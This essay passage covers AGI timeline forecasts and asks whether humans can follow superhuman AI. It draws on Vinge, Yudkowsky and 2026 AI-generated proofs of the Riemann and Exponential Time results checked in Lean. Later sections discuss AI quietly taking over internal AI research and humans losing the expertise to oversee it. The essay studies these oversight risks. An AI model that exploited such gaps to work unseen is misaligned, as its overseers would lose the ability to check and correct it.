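The AI Futures Project gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to do all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. In *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that METR's assessment concerned only the automation of AI research. It contained no evidence about whether an automated researcher could quickly produce AI that is good at everything else, so people who already doubted that step had no new reason to believe in it.

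Tadepalli also tested the staff estimates that some forecasts relied on. In October, Anthropic employees reported working about 12 times as fast with AI, and Tadepalli had earlier used a more cautious estimate of 7. In Greenblatt's model, working 7 times as fast is worth about as much as having 49 times as many researchers. If so, Anthropic should be willing to lose 98% of its researchers, or 91% of its computing power for experiments, rather than give up its best AI. When OpenAI asked its staff a similar question, the median researcher would give up 40% of the team, or 30% of its computing power, to keep current AI instead of going back to GPT-5.2, which implies that AI makes them only about 1.3 times as fast.

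The gap is too large to be convincingly explained by possible differences between the two companies, or by the fact that OpenAI's researchers compared new AI with older AI while Tadepalli imagined Anthropic without frontier AI. People are also less likely to answer carelessly when asked what they would give up than when asked how productive they feel.

Google DeepMind's recovery also made Tadepalli doubt the forecasts of fast progress. The company had fallen behind OpenAI and Anthropic, but by November its new models were competitive on benchmarks again. If better internal AI were the main source of progress, a company with weaker AI should have fallen further behind.

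Mowshowitz takes a position in between, putting the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He would be surprised but not shocked if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He warns that small changes in acceleration can move the date a lot.

Forecasters can revise often and still be using their evidence well. If they are, nobody should be able to guess the direction of their next revision, because anything that makes it predictable should already be in the forecast. The AI Futures Project does fairly well by this test. In 2025 the project moved its dates later, and in 2026 it moved them earlier. In August, Lifland's 80% interval for an Automated Coder ran from June 2027 to October 2070, so a change of a few years in his median was well within what he considered possible.

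Surveys of AI researchers have done worse, because their predicted dates for AGI have only moved earlier, and moved sharply after ChatGPT. Researchers who are repeatedly surprised in the same direction have probably given too little weight to rapid progress. A few surveys can't prove this bias, though, since one invention could have surprised everyone.

The AI Futures Project seems to have revised its forecasts honestly, but with a fragile model. It explained what had changed its forecasts and published results that were embarrassing to it. In December 2025 it postponed its predicted dates by years, largely because it expected less help from AI before full automation. Eleven months later it moved them earlier because AI seemed to be helping much more than it had expected. Both changes depended on how much AI helps, which nobody outside the companies can measure well. Until somebody can, the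 dates will probably keep moving by a year or more at a time.

### Benchmarks and AGI

None of these scores directly tests a forecast of AGI. People underestimated AI's progress on tests, but they may not be expecting AGI too late, because the example of mathematics suggests that progress on tests and progress toward AGI don't go together.

In the 2023 survey, according to VentureBeat's *Survey says there's a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks*, researchers expected AI to take 27 years, until 2050, to solve a problem such as a Millennium Prize problem. They expected AI to outperform people at every task three years earlier, in 2047. AI solved such a mathematics problem in 2026, 24 years early. If their date for AGI were wrong by the same amount, AGI would have arrived in 2023. The researchers were wrong about the order of events as well as the speed, so their error on mathematics can't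 be used to correct their date for AGI.

Accuracy in predicting benchmark scores doesn't show whose AGI forecast to trust either. In Epoch AI's comparison, people who expected AGI soon predicted the 2025 scores about as well as people who expected it much later. Both groups expected similar scores, but they disagreed about what would follow from them.

The underestimates matter more for the automation of AI research, which consists largely of programming and experiments that a computer can grade. In the 2023 survey, the median researcher gave AI a 5% chance of being able to do an AI researcher's job by 2033, and 10% by 2043. The same group's forecasts for simple programming had been years too late. That error is a good reason to think 5% was too low, but it doesn't establish that the right date is 2027.

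## Could people follow what such systems do?

Most AGI forecasts stop when superintelligence arrives. The best-known argument that nobody can see past that point is in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), a paper for a NASA-sponsored symposium. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, called the arrival of greater-than-human intelligence "a point where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules".

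### Vinge's wall

Vinge argued that animals adapt to new problems about as fast as natural selection works, while people solve many problems thousands of times faster because they can imagine what would happen if they tried something. He thought that machines able to run such simulations even faster would make the future as different from the human past as humans are from other animals, and that developments people expected in a million years might arrive within a century. He said he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence came before 2005 or after 2030.

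He thought science fiction writers had noticed the problem first, because they try to describe particular futures. They had once set their most fantastic stories millions of years ahead, but now felt "an opaque wall across the future" much closer to the present.

Vinge still made predictions about the Singularity and what would follow it. He distinguished weak superhumanity, a human-like mind running very fast, from strong superhumanity, a mind of a different kind. A dog's mind running at high speed, he suggested, might not reach a single human insight in a thousand years. He expected strongly superhuman minds to communicate far faster than speech allows, and to copy and merge parts of themselves. He also expected competition to make the Singularity unavoidable if it was possible, though people could still influence how it began. These predictions depend on how computers and competition work,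 so he could make them without guessing what a superhuman mind would think.

### Predicting the winner but not the moves

In his essay *Belief in Intelligence*, Yudkowsky uses chess to work out what an observer can still predict. He imagines watching Garry Kasparov, the former world champion, play a weaker grandmaster. Yudkowsky isn't good enough to tell the two apart by their moves, and his guess at either player's next move would be the move that looked best to him. But he can predict that Kasparov will win.

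A chess player rated 400 points above an opponent should score about 91% of the available points. Someone who knows only the two ratings can estimate that score without being able to predict any of the moves.

Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty*, an entry in an online encyclopedia, applies the same reasoning to Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Kasparov in 1997. As a program gets more intelligent, people become less sure what it will do and more sure what the result will be. Another Arbital entry, *Cognitive uncontainability*, explains that Deep Blue's moves must be hard to predict because anyone who could always predict them could make the same moves and play at least as well.

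Vinge was right that people can't foresee each step a more intelligent system will take, but they may still be able to predict the result. To do that, they need to know the system's goal and the rules it has to follow. Deep Blue's goal was to win, and it could make only legal moves, so even a novice who couldn't predict its next move could know that the move would be legal. An AI that runs a company or a laboratory has far more options, and if people are wrong about its goal, they will be wrong about the result too.

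Mathematics is almost as orderly as chess, since a proof has to reach a stated theorem by permitted steps. That makes the AI proofs of 2026 a good, though fairly easy, test of whether people can follow what such systems do. People could fail to follow the proofs because they come too fast to check or are too complicated to understand, or because a company keeps the work hidden.

### Too fast to check

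In October, OpenAI released its results on 372 open problems as 722 manuscripts. Fortnow (2026), in *Open No More*, wrote the next day that nobody had fully verified the proofs, but that if they held up, theoretical computer science had advanced more in 24 hours than in the previous three decades. If a specialist needed a month to check each manuscript, one person would need about 60 years to check them all. Five weeks after the release, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard pointed out that many of the results had still not gone through some basic tests of computer-checked proofs, according to Torres (2026) in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*.

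Checking the proof of the Riemann hypothesis was a much larger job, but people did it in about a day. This conjecture from 1859 implies that the number of primes below a large number x differs from a standard estimate by not much more than the square root of x. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude. He published no paper, only about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. A person who read a line every ten seconds, forty hours a week, would need about 23 years to finish. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reports that one independent checking program took less than 28 minutes.

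The next day, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Lean community and the community behind Mathlib, its mathematical library, certified that the proof was correct. They had to answer four questions:

- Does the formal statement really express the Riemann hypothesis? Mathlib already contained a version that experts had examined.
- Does the code compile? Dozens of people reported that it did.
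- Does the code prove that statement and not a subtly different one? Two independent tools confirmed that the statements matched.
- Is every step valid? Several checking programs, written by different people in different programming languages, accepted the proof.

People could accept the proof without reading its 17 million lines, as long as they understood a short statement and trusted a few much smaller programs. Sutherland ran the checks with Claude Code, which comes from the same company as the proof, but many other people repeated them, so the result doesn't depend on trusting Claude.

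Speed is therefore a serious problem mainly for work that a computer can't check. OpenAI had formalised some of its October proofs in Lean, but people still have to check any that exist only as ordinary text.

### Too complex to understand

A certificate of correctness doesn't explain why a theorem is true. In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Fields medalist Terence Tao ranked three new AI-assisted proofs by how well people had understood them. He put a readable proof about the motion of fluids first and the Riemann proof last. When Alpöge released his proof, he had not yet mastered much of the mathematics around it. A number theorist cited by Torres said it drew on most of the number theory of the past fifty years.

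Much of the proof's length was unnecessary. On 25 November Luke Sernau, working with Claude and colleagues at Anthropic, posted a version of about 76,000 lines, less than a two-hundredth as long. At ten seconds a line, it would take about five weeks to read. Rubinstein (2026) reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that this version passed all its checks the next day. Sernau's group also posted an edition intended to be readable, which is four times as long, so the shortest proof isn't the easiest to follow.

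Explaining the proof has taken longer than checking or shortening it. Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, used Claude and two other AI systems to write a guide in the style of ordinary number theory. By 22 November it had 265 pages. It derives the Riemann hypothesis from one main inequality, but the inequality depends on thirteen other claims that the guide doesn't prove. According to Torres, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson expects it will take years to distil the ideas.

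People understood another famous result much faster. The Exponential Time Hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a certain kind of logical formula can be true. A formula with n variables has 2ⁿ possible combinations of true and false. The hypothesis held that no algorithm could escape this kind of growth, so that for some fixed c above zero, every algorithm would need at least about 2^(cn) steps. In late October OpenAI published an AI-generated algorithm that, leaving out a constant in the exponent, needs about

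2^(n × log log n / √(log n))

steps. The fraction after n shrinks towards zero as n grows, so it eventually falls below any c, and the hypothesis is false. But it shrinks extremely slowly. With logarithms to base 2, it equals 1 for a formula with 65,536 variables and drops to a half only at 2²⁵⁶ variables, which is close to the number of atoms in the observable universe. The algorithm is therefore no use for solving real problems, and its value lies almost entirely in what people can learn from it.

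People began learning from the proof almost at once. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a blog post from the same week, recommended a simpler proof by Ryan O'Donnell. Both O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali had used a slower algorithm to make the argument clearer. Less than four weeks after the announcement, Siggy (2026) outlined the argument in *The disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis*, on a blog that also covers social criticism and origami. A week later, Cook (2026) reported another simpler proof in *An elementary refutation of ETH*.

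Both results came from leading AI companies within a month of each other, yet people could follow one far more easily than the other. How well people can follow AI's work therefore depends heavily on the problem and on whether anyone has tidied up the answer. A more capable AI might find longer arguments that nobody can simplify, but it might also find shorter ones.

### Hidden from outsiders

Outsiders may also fail to follow AI's work because they can't see it. Alpöge used an internal model, so other mathematicians could check the proof but couldn't try the model on their own problems. Chan and colleagues warn that companies use their new systems internally first, so AI could take over much of AI research before anyone outside noticed. Outsiders also can't see the material Anthropic removed from METR's assessment.

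This secrecy has little to do with Vinge's claim, because people inside the company can see the work, and the company could end the secrecy by publishing it. But Chan and colleagues also point out that as people do less of the research, they may lose the expertise they need to recognise mistakes. Publishing everything would then no longer be enough for people to follow the work.

### Solving without understanding

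In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026), Tao and 24 other Fields medallists objected to AI companies using famous problems as a benchmark. They accepted that AI could solve major problems, but described solving them as "only a tool and proxy" for understanding. In the past, a solution to a famous problem was a sure sign of new ideas. Mathematicians then discussed and simplified those ideas for years, until students could learn them from a textbook. The medallists feared that a stream of hurried solutions would interrupt this process.

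A week earlier, Tao had given the example of the Navier–Stokes problem, which is to determine whether the equations for fluid flow can break down. A solution would make little practical difference, because engineers and weather forecasters already know from experience how far they can trust their simulations. The problem was valuable because work on it led to new mathematics. Tao (2026) worried that an AI solution could spoil it as a source of further advances, and OpenAI announced a solution five days later.

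*After Math* (De Toffoli and Duede, 2026) reports that the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster called this "a Deep Blue–Kasparov moment". The comparison also shows the limits of Yudkowsky's answer to Vinge. Knowing who will win may be enough for a chess spectator, but a mathematician who knows only that a theorem is true has missed most of what a proof can teach.

Not all mathematicians agreed with the declaration. In *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter*, Gowers (2026) accepts that mathematics faces a crisis, but says that some mathematicians mainly want to solve problems and value understanding as a means to that end. In *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind points out that mathematicians already rely on theorems they haven't fully digested. For instance, the proof that classifies the finite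 simple groups runs to thousands of pages, more than any one person can absorb.

A correct proof produced with AI may have parts that nobody has ever understood. For each part of the older proofs, at least one person had understood it well enough to write it down, though Nguyen is right that no single mathematician has ever understood everything.

In *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026), the programme committee of a leading conference in theoretical computer science says that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. To try to make sure that somebody understands each paper, the conference now requires a video in which an author explains the work. An author could memorise a script, so a video is weak evidence of deep understanding, but it should discourage people from submitting papers they can't explain at all.

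### Explanations from AI

AI can also help people follow its work, as it did with the shorter Riemann proof and Rubinstein's guide. It can help them check human work too. On the day Alpöge released his proof, the mathematician Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page proof of the same hypothesis that Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. An expert had been reading the draft for months. Torres reports that within about eight hours, several people using AI models had told Vakil about problems in it.

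But an explanation is harder to check than a formal proof. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen found, in a paper that Torres summarises, that OpenAI's Lean proof for Navier–Stokes doesn't correspond to the written proof that came with it. People who study the written proof may therefore be learning an argument that no computer has checked. Rubinstein's guide has a similar weakness, because the Lean certificate doesn't show whether the guide describes the proof correctly.

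The most important decisions in AI research have no formal check. The proof checker Lean can confirm that an argument proves the Riemann hypothesis, but there is no agreed statement of what makes a research direction good. Chan and colleagues cite evidence that AI can sometimes predict better than experts which research ideas will work, although METR found the models' judgment poor in other tests. If people can't follow the reasons for such a prediction, they have to judge the AI by its results.

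Judging an AI by its track record works well when the AI is much better than people and the results come quickly. Suppose experts pick successful projects half the time. If an AI is right 80% of the time, about 20 projects are enough to show with reasonable confidence that it does better. If it is right 60% of the time, it takes about 200. A company could run 200 short experiments in a few weeks, but it could not realistically run 200 research programmes that each take several years. Success at short experiments might not carry over to longer programmes, and a second AI's opinion would help only if people had some independent reason to trust it.

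The cases from 2026 support what Vinge claimed about individual steps. AI systems found arguments that experts hadn't foreseen, and produced them faster than people could read them. But mathematicians didn't have to discard their models. They knew what each proof was supposed to establish, and could confirm it when a computer could check the proof. They also understood the main idea of the argument about the Exponential Time Hypothesis within weeks.

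People also chose the questions these systems worked on and wrote the rules they worked under. Vinge was mostly concerned with strongly superhuman minds, which might choose their own questions, and a proof of an old conjecture can't show whether people could follow such minds. People are likely to lose track of what AI systems are doing earlier in AI research than in mathematics, because an AI that chooses research directions already works without a formal definition of success.
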